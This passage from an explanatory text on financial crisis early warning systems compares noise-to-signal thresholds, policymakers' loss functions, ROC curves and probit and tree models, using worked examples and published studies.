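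The inverse ratio is a natural weight, since it is also the factor by which a signal multiplies the odds of a crisis. But the index adds these factors. If the exchange rate and exports were independent evidence, and the absence of other signals carried no information, their factors would multiply and the probability would be about 84 percent. In practice, indicators overlap. A fall in reserves, for instance, can set off both the reserves indicator and the ratio of broad money to reserves, so multiplying their factors would count the same fall twice and exaggerate the probability. Estimating the probability from past frequencies avoids this, but it gives every combination of signals with the same total the same probability. For example, signals from reserves, broad money relative to reserves, excess M1 and domestic credit also add up to 7.4, so they get the same 46 percent.

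Kaminsky tested the indexes with a score equal to twice the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a crisis, 0 for none), so lower scores are better. In pre-crisis months, always forecasting the base rate scored 1.008, the real exchange rate alone 0.979, the simple count 0.965 and the weighted index 0.862. In tranquil months, the real exchange rate scored 0.115, the simple count 0.113 and the weighted index 0.110. The weights helped mostly in the months before crises, but these scores come from the same data used to set the weights and probabilities.

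An official still has to decide what probability should trigger an alarm. Berg and Pattillo tried two cut-offs on their own version of the weighted index, using 6,860 monthly observations from 1970 to April 1995, of which 1,229 preceded a crisis. A cut-off of 50 percent gave 205 alarms, of which 115 were correct. A cut-off of 25 percent gave 1,342 alarms, of which 501 were correct. The noise-to-signal ratios work out to 0.17 and 0.37, so the 1998 rule would select the 50 percent cut-off, which misses 91 percent of the pre-crisis months.

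## Why the lowest noise-to-signal ratio can be the wrong target

In Berg and Pattillo's test, the 50 percent cut-off has the lower noise-to-signal ratio. The 25 percent cut-off catches more than four times as many pre-crisis months but raises about nine times as many false alarms. Which is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a crisis than to raise a false alarm, and the 1998 rule leaves that out.

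### What the rule maximizes

Minimizing the ratio makes each alarm as reliable as possible. The probability of a crisis after a signal is one minus the share of alarms that are false, or hp/[hp + f(1 − p)], where p is again the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate. Dividing the top and bottom by h, and writing N for the noise-to-signal ratio f/h, gives

P(crisis given signal) = p / [p + N(1 − p)]

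In the 200-month example from the previous section, this probability is 60 percent at the top 5 percent of readings, which the rule selects, and 38 percent at the top 30 percent.

The base rate is fixed within a sample, so the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio (N) always has the most reliable alarms. But choosing the threshold by N alone considers the hit rate only relative to the false alarm rate. A hit rate of 60 percent with a false alarm rate of 12 percent gives an N of 0.2, and so does a hit rate of 5 percent with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. These two thresholds therefore rank equally, although the first catches twelve times as many pre-crisis months.

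In the example, the rule chooses a threshold that catches 6 of the 48 pre-crisis months. Only one of the two months beyond the top 1 percent threshold came before a crisis. If both had, N would have been zero there, and the rule would have chosen that threshold, which catches only 2 of the 48. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2021), in *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction*, cite earlier work showing that when crises are rare, minimizing the ratio tends to produce such extreme thresholds and so misses many crises.

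Kaminsky and Reinhart's results for banking crises show the same pattern. The three indicators with the lowest ratios were the real exchange rate, share prices and the money multiplier. Their false alarm rates were only 8 to 9 percent, but they gave no signal in 73 to 79 percent of pre-crisis months (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2005, *Cross-Country Empirical Studies of Systemic Bank Distress*). Even the indicator with the highest hit rate, the real interest rate, signalled in only 30 percent of those months. Some of these misses are harmless, since one timely signal per crisis may be enough, but the ratio doesn't distinguish them from serious ones.

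### Putting a price on both errors

The alternative is to state how bad each type of error is and choose the threshold that does the least total harm. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2000) did this in *Monitoring Banking Sector Fragility*, for a model that combines several indicators into one probability of a banking crisis. The threshold is the probability at which an official would act. Their loss function combines the harm of acting when no crisis is coming with the harm of doing nothing when one is, using the model's past error rates to estimate how likely each mistake is. Those harms differ between decision-makers, so the best threshold does too. In an earlier version of the paper (1999), they concluded that economists and officials would have to develop such systems together.

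Bussière and Fratzscher proposed a different loss function in 2008. As Alessi and Detken (2009) describe it in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, the function counts missed crises and all signals, right or wrong, as losses to the official. This makes sense if every signal leads to costly action. The net benefit of a correct signal is then the harm that action prevents minus the cost of acting.

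Alessi and Detken's own version charges only for mistakes. The miss rate, C/(A+C), is the share of pre-crisis observations without a signal, and the loss is

L = θ × (miss rate) + (1 − θ) × (false alarm rate)

The weight θ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher θ means that the official minds missed crises more. An official can always ignore the indicator. Never signalling gives a miss rate of 1 and a loss of θ, and always signalling gives a false alarm rate of 1 and a loss of 1 − θ. Alessi and Detken therefore measure how far an indicator improves on the better of these two policies:

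usefulness = min(θ, 1 − θ) − L

A perfect indicator has a usefulness of min(θ, 1 − θ), which is at most 0.5. A negative value means the official would do better without the indicator. In the 200-month example, usefulness takes the following values.

| Share of readings that count as signals | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.4 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40% | −0.166 | −0.075 | 0.016 | 0.107 |
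| Top 30% | −0.099 | −0.027 | 0.046 | **0.118** |
| Top 20% | −0.041 | 0.011 | **0.063** | 0.115 |
| Top 10% | −0.002 | **0.027** | 0.056 | 0.085 |
| Top 5% | **0.004** | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.049 |
| Top 1% | −0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

With equal weights, the best threshold is the top 30 percent, which is more than twice as useful as the top 5 percent. The top 5 percent is best at θ = 0.2, but its usefulness there is only 0.004, so an official with those preferences would lose almost nothing by ignoring the indicator. At θ = 0.6, none of the six thresholds is as good as treating every month as a pre-crisis month.

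The top 5 percent is the best choice at a low θ because the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio is the last to remain useful as θ falls. When θ is 0.5 or less, usefulness equals θh − (1 − θ)f, which is positive only if the ratio N is below θ/(1 − θ). That limit is 1 at θ = 0.5 but only 0.25 at θ = 0.2. The 1998 rule in effect chooses the threshold for someone who minds false alarms so much that they would almost rather ignore the indicator. In the example, the top 5 percent is best only for θ between about 0.17 and 0.24, and below 0.17 no threshold is worth using.

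The same calculation shows which of Berg and Pattillo's two cut-offs is more useful. At θ = 0.5, the 50 percent cut-off has a usefulness of 0.04 and the 25 percent cut-off 0.13. The looser 25 percent cut-off is better for any θ above about 0.3.

### A test on asset price booms

Alessi and Detken, both at the European Central Bank, applied their measure to asset price booms in 18 OECD countries, using quarterly data from 1970 to 2007. They chose booms partly because they are more common than banking crises. They defined a boom as a period of at least three quarters in which an inflation-adjusted index of share and property prices stayed more than 1.75 standard deviations above its trend. They classed a boom as costly if the economy then grew at least 3 percentage points less than its potential over three years. Their scoring period, 1979 to early 2002, had 24 costly booms and 10 others.

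They tested how well each of 89 indicators warned of a costly boom within the next six quarters. They calculated the trends and thresholds for each quarter using only earlier data, but chose the percentile behind each threshold using the whole scoring period, so the results are partly in-sample. The table gives the best indicator for each θ when every country uses the same percentile. The noise-to-signal ratios are calculated from the two rates.

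| θ | Best indicator | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Usefulness | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Global M1 gap | 38% | 6% | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | Global M1 gap | 38% | 6% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | Global private credit gap | 82% | 32% | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | Global private credit gap | 82% | 32% | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | Global private credit gap | 88% | 41% | 0.17 | 0.47 |
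| 0.8 | Real GDP gap | 99% | 63% | 0.07 | 0.64 |

The two global gaps measure how far the ratio of M1 or private credit to GDP is above its trend, averaged over the 18 countries. The real GDP gap compares each country's output with its own trend.

The M1 gap has a much lower noise-to-signal ratio than the credit gap. But at the threshold that gives this ratio, the M1 gap has a usefulness of 0.16 for an official who weights missed booms and false alarms equally, compared with 0.25 for the credit gap. The credit gap correctly signals in more than twice as many of the quarters before a costly boom. For 95 percent of the booms, it gave at least one signal in time or in the first three quarters of the boom. The choice of θ therefore affects which indicator to watch as well as where to set its threshold.

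The gains are large only when the weights are fairly balanced. Alessi and Detken call the improvement marginal at θ = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, even though some of the ratios at θ = 0.2 were as low as 0.12, which is excellent by the standards of the literature. The credit gap is also a global average, so a common percentile gives all 18 countries the same signal in the same quarter, a limitation that none of these scores reflect. The IMF therefore can't use it to identify which country is at risk, though it may help a central bank decide when to worry.

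### How much a rare crisis should count

Alessi and Detken's θ weights two error rates that have different denominators. In the 200-month example, one more missed month raises the miss rate by 1/48, while one more false signal raises the false alarm rate by 1/152, so at θ = 0.5 a missed month counts as much as 3.2 false signals. If only 2 percent of months preceded a crisis, a missed month would count as much as 49 false signals at the same θ, even though the official's view of how harmful each error is had not changed.

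Sarlin (2013), in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, proposed a loss function that takes the base rate into account. It applies the weights to individual observations:

L = μ × (missed crises / all observations) + (1 − μ) × (false signals / all observations)

At μ = 0.5, one missed month counts as much as one false signal. Sarlin also let observations carry different weights, so missing a crisis in a large economy can count more than missing one in a small economy.

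The two versions can lead to very different thresholds even when their weights seem the same. In the example, tightening the threshold from the top 30 percent to the top 5 percent removes 33 false signals and adds 17 missed months. At μ = 0.5, this lowers the loss because 33 is more than 17. The top 5 percent ties with the top 10 percent for the lowest loss, with 46 errors each. At θ = 0.5, the 17 extra missed months count as much as 54 false signals, so the same change raises the loss.

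Sarlin and von Schweinitz show that the two versions agree once the weights are converted. With a base rate p, the condition is

θ/(1 − θ) = [μ/(1 − μ)] × [p/(1 − p)]

In the example, θ = 0.5 corresponds to μ = 0.76, and both select the top 30 percent, so the disagreement is about how officials should express their preferences. Sarlin and von Schweinitz point out that if an official's view of the costs stays constant, θ has to change whenever the base rate does.

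Alessi and Detken (2014) replied to Sarlin's paper in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, arguing that this approach is not robust to small changes in the preference parameter and is hard to use for policy. They recommended keeping the simpler version. Their concern about robustness is justified when crises are very rare. With a base rate of 2 percent, raising μ from 0.97 to 0.99 is equivalent to raising θ from 0.40 to 0.67, which could easily change the chosen threshold, and few officials could say which of those two values of μ was theirs. With a base rate of 20 percent, which Sarlin and von Schweinitz consider typical of these samples, raising μ from 0.79 to 0.81 moves θ only from 0.48 to 0.52.

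Sarlin's version describes more clearly what an official is trading off. Much of the fragility arises because μ is just below 1 whenever a missed month is considered much worse than a false signal. A μ of 0.97 means that a missed month is as bad as 32 false signals, and a μ of 0.99 means 99. An official could give this ratio directly, though it would still be a rough guess. In practice the choice of version often matters little. Sarlin and von Schweinitz report that researchers tend to set μ near the share of tranquil observations. If μ equals that share exactly, the formula gives θ = 0.5, so both versions choose the same threshold. But then the weight comes from the data rather than from anyone's preferences.

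### When the ratio is a reasonable choice

The noise-to-signal ratio avoids this dispute because nobody has to state a preference. It also gives each indicator a single score, and the formula doesn't involve the base rate, so it is convenient for a first ranking of a long list of candidates.

Choosing the lowest ratio also suits people whose warnings are taken less seriously if they are often false. If a finance minister will act only on a warning that is more likely right than wrong, signaling on the top 5 percent of readings in the example can prompt action, but signaling on the top 30 percent can't, even though it catches more crises. Sarlin and von Schweinitz give the cost of public announcements and the loss of reputation as reasons for a μ as low as 0.2. But at μ = 0.2, the best policy in the example is never to signal. The 1998 rule would still choose the top 5 percent, because it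 doesn't compare its best threshold with never signaling.

The ratio can still be used alongside a minimum hit rate, as in the BIS rule that a red alert must have predicted at least two thirds of past crises. In the example, requiring the rule to catch at least a third of the pre-crisis months would lead to a threshold at the top 20 percent, and requiring half would lead to the top 40 percent. Each is the strictest threshold that meets the requirement, because the ratio keeps falling as the threshold tightens toward the top 5 percent. The minimum hit rate therefore almost entirely determines the threshold, and it expresses a preference just as θ does. It is easier to explain to a minister, but it doesn't account for the false signals that come with the extra hits. Moving from the top 30 percent to the top 40 percent adds 4 good signals and 16 false ones.

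Alessi and Detken also suggest looking at both error rates for each threshold and picking an acceptable pair. For the global M1 gap in the euro area, they thought the 85th percentile looked reasonable. It missed 40 percent of the quarters before a costly boom and gave false alarms in 20 percent of the others.

Ferrari and Pirovano (2015), in *Early Warning Indicators for Banking Crises*, derive thresholds from an indicator's average behavior in different conditions, without weighing the two errors against each other. They then sort the indicator's readings into zones of increasing concern. These zones performed about as well as thresholds from a loss function, and better for some indicators. Officials who can't agree on a θ may therefore lose little accuracy without one, but someone still has to decide which zone calls for action.

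### Where the weights could come from

Alessi and Detken think a θ below 0.5 is realistic for central bankers, though they allow that the 2008 crisis may have raised it. A central bank that misses a boom can still soften the bust by cutting interest rates and lending to banks, but if it ends a boom because of a false alarm, it will face public anger. Even after a correct alarm, critics may say that policy was too tight, because nobody can observe the crisis it prevented. Some of these reasons are about blame, which helps explain central bankers' preferences but does less to justify them.

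Sarlin and von Schweinitz consider μ = 0.8 the most realistic value, which makes a missed crisis four times as bad as a false alarm. With a base rate of 20 percent, this corresponds to θ = 0.5, and even a θ of 0.4 makes a missed crisis 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

In principle, the weights could come from estimates of what crises cost, and those costs are large. *Assessing Financial Vulnerability*, written while the Asian crisis was still under way, reports more than a dozen banking crises in which the public cost of the rescue was at least 10 percent of GDP. Its projected costs of recapitalizing banks were about 58 percent of GDP in Indonesia, 30 percent in Thailand and 16 percent in South Korea. Alessi and Detken cite estimates that Finland lost output worth 21 percent of GDP in the early 1990s and Sweden 11 percent.

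But the value of a warning is limited to the part of that damage that acting on it can prevent. Raising interest rates may prevent less damage than it causes. Svensson (2016), in *How Robust Is the Result...*, finds that the costs of raising rates to protect financial stability substantially exceed the benefits. Adrian and Liang reply that this result depends critically on assumptions, including how likely a crisis is and how much unemployment it causes. If Svensson is right, a central bank shouldn't raise rates even after a correct alarm, so it has no use for a threshold that triggers rate increases.

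The effectiveness of preventive action can matter more than any other number in the calculation. In this version of the example, the 200 months are separate cases, a crisis costs 20 percent of GDP, and preventive action costs 1 percent. If action prevents 15 percent of the damage, it saves 3 percent of GDP, or 2 percent after its own cost. A missed crisis is then twice as bad as a false alarm, and the best threshold is the top 20 percent of readings. If action prevents only 7.5 percent of the damage, the net saving is 0.5 percent of GDP, and the best policy is never to act. If it prevents 30 percent, the net saving is 5 percent, and acting in every case beats all six thresholds. Economists would have to know the effect of a preventive policy fairly precisely to derive a useful θ from it, and Svensson's dispute with Adrian and Liang suggests that they don't know it that precisely for interest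 rates.

The weights also depend on how policymakers respond to an alarm. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache propose their model as a preliminary screen, which would reduce spending on precautions by limiting closer monitoring to countries that look fragile. Examining a country's banks more closely costs far less than raising interest rates, so it can justify a much looser threshold on the same indicator.

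## Judging an indicator at every threshold with ROC curves

Officials who weigh missed crises and false alarms differently need different thresholds for the same indicator, so a researcher comparing two indicators may not know which thresholds to use. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve removes the need to choose by showing the hit rate and false alarm rate at every threshold. Engineers developed it for radar during the Second World War, and medical researchers now use it to judge diagnostic tests.

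An ROC curve plots the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. It starts with a threshold so strict that no month counts as a signal, so both rates are zero. As the threshold is gradually relaxed in the 200-month example, each pre-crisis month that becomes a signal moves the curve up by 1/48, and each tranquil month that does so moves it right by 1/152. Once every month is a signal, both rates are 100 percent. The curve for a useless indicator follows the diagonal because both rates rise at the same pace, while the curve for a perfect indicator goes straight up the left side and then along the top.

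| Share of readings that count as signals | False alarm rate (across) | Hit rate (up) | Slope of line from the origin | Slope of curve from previous point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Top 5% | 2.6% | 12.5% | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Top 10% | 5.9% | 22.9% | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Top 20% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Top 30% | 24.3% | 47.9% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Top 40% | 34.9% | 56.3% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
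| All | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The curve climbs steeply, then bends to the right. It ends in a long straight line from the top 40 percent threshold to the upper-right corner, because the researcher tried no thresholds in between.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the ROC curve in one number. Each segment of the curve is the top of a trapezoid, whose area is its width times the average of its two heights. Between the top 10 and top 20 percent, for instance, the width is 0.086 and the average height is 0.302, which gives an area of 0.026. The areas of the seven trapezoids add up to an AUC of 0.64.

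That number also means that a randomly chosen pre-crisis month has a 64 percent chance of having a more worrying reading than a randomly chosen tranquil month, with ties counted as half. A useless indicator would score 50 percent and a perfect one 100.

### The two earlier rules on the curve

The slope of a line from the origin to any point on the curve is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is the inverse of the noise-to-signal ratio. The 1998 rule therefore selects the point where this line is steepest, which here is the top 5 percent.

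The noise-to-signal rule tends toward extreme thresholds because it picks the point on the ROC curve with the steepest line from the origin. If the curve flattens steadily, that is always the first point, which is the strictest threshold available. The rule avoids this in the example only because the curve gets steeper after its first point. The BIS requirement to catch at least two thirds of crises restricts the search to the part of the curve that meets that minimum, as Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann show in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*.

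The loss function leads to a different point. With a weight of θ on the miss rate, an extra percentage point of false alarms is worth accepting if it brings at least (1 − θ)/θ extra points of hits. The best threshold is therefore where the slope of the curve equals (1 − θ)/θ. At θ = 0.4 that slope is 1.5. The example's curve has a slope of 1.7 just before the top 20 percent and 1.1 just after, so the best threshold is the top 20 percent. At θ = 0.5 the required slope is 1, and the best threshold is the top 30 percent, where the curve is highest above the diagonal.

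In *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (2012), a draft, Drehmann and Juselius derive the required slope directly from costs:

slope = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of acting / (damage prevented − cost of acting)]

Here p is the base rate. If, as before, acting costs 1 percent of GDP and prevents damage worth 3 percent, the slope is 152/48 × 1/2, or about 1.6, which again leads to the top 20 percent. But Drehmann and Juselius doubt that anyone knows these costs. They cite simulations in which realistic values were consistent with caring almost entirely about missed crises or almost entirely about false alarms. They therefore judge indicators by the area under the curve, which can be calculated without knowing the costs. Because the area doesn't take costs into account, it can't be used to choose a threshold. The four thresholds that were each best for some θ between 0.2 and 0.5 all lie on the same curve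 and so have the same area.

### ROC curves in crisis research

Schularick and Taylor (2012), in *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, used the ROC curve to test whether rapid lending growth warns of financial crises. They assembled annual data for 14 developed countries from 1870 to 2008 and estimated the probability of a crisis from the previous five years of growth in inflation-adjusted bank loans. Crises began in just under 4 percent of the observations. The area under the curve was 0.72, which they compare with about 0.75 for newly published diagnostic tests for prostate cancer.

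Adding data on which years had been bad across all countries raised the area under the ROC curve for a simpler version of the model from 0.72 to 0.95. This information helps because crises come in waves, but nobody has it in advance. A fairer test used only past data to forecast each year after 1983. The area was 0.65, compared with 0.76 for the same years when the model was fitted to the whole sample. The standard error was 0.07, so the result is better than guessing but imprecise.

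Schularick and Taylor also compared credit with broad money. After the Second World War, the area under the curve was 0.72 for credit and 0.66 for money. They conclude that credit matters and money doesn't, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 24 percent of the time if the two were equally good indicators. Their conclusion has further support, because the money model's best point was not significantly above the diagonal.

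A formal comparison of this kind has to account for both curves coming from the same crises. If a sample happens to contain unusually predictable crises, both areas will be high, so the difference between them is less uncertain than two separate margins of error would suggest. To account for this overlap, Candelon, Dumitrescu and Hurlin (2009), in *Early Warning Systems*, borrowed a test by DeLong and colleagues from medical statistics, and they took much of the rest of their method from credit scoring, where banks check how well a score separates borrowers who default from those who repay.

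They applied it to currency crises in 12 Asian and Latin American countries, using monthly data from 1985 to 2005. Their preferred model had an area under the ROC curve above 0.73 in every country. They also looked for the threshold that best balanced the hit rate against the false alarm rate. One of their criteria minimizes the sum of the miss rate and the false alarm rate, which is equivalent to minimizing the loss function with θ = 0.5. Minimizing the noise-to-signal ratio always gave a stricter threshold, as expected from the shape of the curve.

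Candelon and colleagues warn that the test may fail to detect real differences in small samples. It can also detect differences that aren't real, because it treats each month as separate evidence. With a 24-month window, the 48 pre-crisis months in the example could come from just two crises. In more recent work on sudden stops, Basu, Perrelli and Xin put a confidence interval around the difference in performance between models. They find that this can reveal a significant ranking that separate intervals for each model would hide.

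### Timing and stability

A high area under the ROC curve is of little use if the warning comes too late. Drehmann and Juselius (2014), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, added requirements for timing and stability. Officials usually watch a trend for a while before acting on it, and banks then have a year to comply when regulators raise capital requirements under Basel III. Their draft calls for a warning at least one and a half to two years ahead, but no more than about five, since political resistance can build up while a boom continues. The signal should also persist as the crisis approaches, because officials can't base sensible policy on one that keeps switching on and off.

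They found that the credit-to-GDP gap and the debt service ratio were the two best indicators. The credit-to-GDP gap is the difference between the ratio of private credit to GDP and its long-run trend. The debt service ratio is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments.

To check timing, they calculated a separate area for each quarter before a crisis. Aldasoro and colleagues later did the same with 19 crises, 12 of them connected with 2008:

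| Quarters before the crisis | Credit-to-GDP gap | Debt service ratio | Property price gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.43 |

The credit gap is steady throughout, while the debt service ratio improves as the crisis approaches. The difference between them is not statistically significant. The property price gap, which measures how far prices are above trend, fails the stability requirement. Prices often start falling before a crisis, so the gap's signal weakens in the last year. Officials could easily mistake the fall in prices at that point for a healthy correction.

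Drehmann and Juselius got much higher areas than these in a 2012 draft, when they scored all signals in the five years before a crisis together. The credit gap had an area of 0.93, and even GDP growth reached 0.75, though it was close to useless in nearly every individual quarter. They attribute much of the high scores to the long window. It probably raises scores by giving an indicator many chances to be right. If one signal in 20 quarters is enough to catch a crisis, an indicator that signals at random in 10 percent of quarters will catch 88 percent of crises. Areas are therefore comparable only if the researchers counted hits in the same way.

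### What the area leaves out

The area under the ROC curve is the average hit rate, with all false alarm rates from 0 to 100 percent weighted equally. Most of those rates are of no practical interest. In the 200-month example, 0.51 of the total area of 0.64 comes from the part of the curve where the indicator signals in more than a third of tranquil months.

This can put the wrong indicator first when two curves cross. Suppose a second indicator covers the same 200 months:

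| False signals | Good signals, first indicator | Good signals, second indicator |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11 | 6 |
| 22 | 18 | 14 |
| 53 | 27 | 32 |

The second indicator has the larger area under its curve, 0.66 against 0.64, because it does better at loose thresholds. An official who can tolerate at most 22 false signals should still prefer the first.

Schularick and Taylor's postwar curves for credit and money also meet near the corners. Schularick and Taylor dismiss those regions because they think policymakers are unlikely to want to operate there. That is reasonable if missed crises carry substantial weight, but the 1998 rule often selects thresholds close to the bottom left corner.

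One remedy is the partial area, which covers only the false alarm rates an official would accept. Up to 22 false signals, or a false alarm rate of 14.5 percent, the first indicator has an average hit rate of 23 percent and the second 15 percent, compared with 7 percent for guessing. The partial area therefore reverses the full area's ranking. But someone has to choose the limit, which requires some of the judgment about how to weigh missed crises against false alarms that the full area avoided. A limit of 53 false signals would nearly eliminate the first indicator's lead, with average hit rates of 37 and 34 percent.

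The area also does not depend on the base rate. If every tranquil month were counted ten times, false signals and tranquil months would both increase tenfold, so the ROC curve would stay the same, but there would be ten times as many false signals for each good one. A precision–recall curve shows this effect because it plots precision, the share of signals that are correct, against recall, another name for the hit rate.

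Take a much better indicator, whose ROC curve runs through the three points below and has an area of 0.89.

| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct alarms, base rate 20% | Correct alarms, base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| 75% | 10% | 65% | 13% |
| 90% | 20% | 53% | 8% |

The ROC curve and its area do not change with the base rate, but the share of alarms that are correct does. At all three thresholds, most alarms are correct when the base rate is 20 percent, but at least four in five are false when it is 2 percent, which is about the rate for banking crises within a year.

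Precision is closer to what a finance minister wants to know, but it is harder to compare across studies. An indicator that signals at random has a precision equal to the base rate, so halving the crisis window can lower the whole curve even if the indicator separates pre-crisis months from other months as well as before. Aldasoro and colleagues report that a crisis followed about half the breaches of their thresholds, and caution that this figure is much more sensitive to the sample than the thresholds are.

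## Single thresholds compared with models of crisis probability

A threshold discards most of the information in an indicator. An official using the signals approach learns that a currency's overvaluation is in the worst tenth of its history, but not whether it barely crossed the threshold or is the worst on record. The approach also checks each indicator separately, so a country with several indicators just short of their thresholds gets no signal. The main alternative is a regression that estimates the probability of a crisis from the actual values of all the indicators.

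The two usual regressions for this are the probit and the logit. Berg and Coke (2004), in *Autocorrelation-Corrected Standard Errors in Panel Probits*, set out the probit that Berg and Pattillo developed for currency crises. In full it is

P(crisis within 24 months) = F(β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + β₅X₅)

The five X's are the overvaluation of the real exchange rate, the 12-month changes in reserves and exports, the current account balance relative to GDP, and the ratio of broad money to reserves. Each β is a weight, and the weighted sum is a score that can take any value. F, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50 percent, −1 gives 16 percent and −2 gives 2 percent. The researcher chooses the weights that make the observed pattern of crises and quiet months most probable.

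A logit works the same way with a slightly different curve in place of F. The choice between them seems to matter little, because *Comparing the Performance of Logit and Probit Early Warning Systems* found that the two did about equally well out of sample.

As in the signals approach, Berg and Pattillo measured each variable as a percentile of the country's own history. A hypothetical probit with two such variables has the score −2.5 + 1.5p + q, where p is the percentile of overvaluation and q is the percentile of reserve losses, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares its probabilities with the signals from a threshold at the worst 10 percent of readings.

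| Overvaluation percentile | Reserve loss percentile | Signals | Probit probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 11% |
| 89 | 50 | 0 | 25% |
| 91 | 50 | 1 | 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 1 | 30% |
| 89 | 89 | 0 | 39% |

The second and third countries are almost identical, but only the third gets a signal. The last country gets no signals, although it has the highest probability of a crisis.

### Testing for a jump at the threshold

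The signals approach would lose nothing by ignoring these differences if the risk of a crisis really jumped at the threshold and was flat on either side of it. In *Predicting Currency Crises* (1999), Berg and Pattillo tested that assumption using the same data and crisis definition as Kaminsky and colleagues. For a single indicator, such a test can take the form

P = F(α₀ + α₁p + α₂I + α₃(p − T)I)

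where T is the threshold and I is 1 beyond it and 0 otherwise. The slope below the threshold is α₁, the jump at the threshold is α₂, and α₃ is any change in the slope beyond it. If the signals approach describes risk correctly, α₂ is positive and both α₁ and α₃ are zero. If risk rises steadily, α₁ is positive and the other two are zero. The equation "nests" both descriptions, meaning that each is a special case of it, so the data can show which one fits better.

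Berg and Pattillo found that the data did not generally support a threshold with special significance. Their probit models also generally forecast better than the signals approach. The size of the improvement is less clear, and *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* describes the probit as only slightly better.

Berg and Coke later showed that probits of this kind overstate the precision of their estimates. A model that misses a coming crisis in one month will probably miss it in the next, so successive months are not independent evidence. Berg and Pattillo's probit used 5,025 monthly observations, of which 16 percent preceded a crisis. Those 800 or so months would fill only about 34 complete crisis windows.

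Berg and Coke generated 500 artificial data sets with similarly persistent variables. The standard formula understated the uncertainty of the weights by about a third for export growth, the least persistent variable, and by a factor of more than four for the most persistent ones. When they corrected the formula and applied it to the real data, three of the five variables remained clearly significant. The signals approach avoids the problem only because it gives no standard errors. Understating uncertainty would make a jump look significant too often, so it can't explain the lack of support for thresholds. It may, however, have made the slopes look more certain than they were.

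Even so, a method that describes risk badly can forecast well. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reviewed models that IMF staff had tracked since 1999. One of the two long-horizon models did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores, while the evidence on the other was unclear. Wiseman and colleagues cite this review as showing that the signals approach does better on new data than standard logits. One reason may be that it has less to estimate from a small number of crises. The signals approach is also insensitive to extreme values, though replacing each variable's values with their ranks gives a probit much of the same protection.

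Thresholds have recently returned in recession forecasting. Billakanti and Shin (2025) replace each predictor's continuous value with a yes-or-no measure of whether it is unusually weak, using a cut-off estimated from past data. They report that these measures can capture the discrete nature of rare events such as US recessions. The result suggests that discarding information can sometimes help a model that estimates probabilities, although a recession isn't a financial crisis.

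### A probability still needs a cut-off

Someone who receives a crisis probability of 26 percent still has to decide whether to act on it. Berg and Pattillo re-estimated Frankel and Rose's probit model for currency crashes on annual data from 1970 to 1996, with 464 observations and 60 crashes. A cut-off of 50 percent gave 16 alarms, of which 10 were correct, and missed 50 crashes. A cut-off of 25 percent gave 57 alarms, of which 26 were correct, and missed 34 crashes. The lower cut-off caught more crashes but gave more false alarms, which is the same trade-off as with a single indicator.

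A probability makes it easier to derive the cut-off from costs. Suppose preventive action costs K and would prevent damage worth D if a crisis were coming. Acting is worthwhile when the probability times D exceeds K, so the cut-off is K/D. If action costs 1 percent of GDP and prevents damage worth 3 percent, an official should act on any probability above one third. An official who faces different costs can use the same model with a different cut-off.

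In the 200-month example, this rule again selects the top 20 percent of readings. Months with readings between the top 10 and top 20 percent have a 35 percent chance of preceding a crisis, just above one third, while those between the top 20 and top 30 percent have only a 25 percent chance.

All this assumes that the probabilities are accurate. In Berg and Pattillo's figures, lowering the cut-off from 50 to 25 percent added 41 alarms, of which 39 percent were correct, roughly what one would expect for probabilities between 25 and 50 percent. But they estimated the model on these same observations, and its probabilities could be much less accurate for new crises.

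### Trees and forests

A decision tree applies several thresholds in sequence. A hypothetical tree for banking crises first separates countries with external debt above 15 percent of GDP from the rest. Then, for the high-debt countries only, it separates years by whether the real US interest rate was above 1 percent. Suppose crises followed 12 percent of the observations with high debt and high rates, 5 percent of those with high debt and low rates, and 2 percent of the others. The interest rate threshold then matters only for countries above the debt threshold, a pattern that two separate signals can't represent.

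To build a tree, a computer tries every possible cut-off on every variable and keeps the one that best separates crises from other observations. It then repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. Hellwig (2021), in *Predicting Fiscal Crises*, describes the signals approach as a special case of this method that uses very short trees, and Kaminsky's combined index as, in effect, a collection of such trees.

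Trees with many splits tend to overfit, matching quirks of the past data that won't recur. A random forest reduces this problem by combining hundreds or thousands of trees. Each tree uses a random sample containing about two thirds of the observations. At each split, the algorithm can use only a random selection of the variables, often a third of them, so the trees differ from one another. The forest's score can be the share of trees that predict a crisis. Each tree is a weak predictor, but many of their errors cancel out. If the trees put the debt threshold at slightly different levels, averaging them also makes the score rise gradually through that range instead of jumping.

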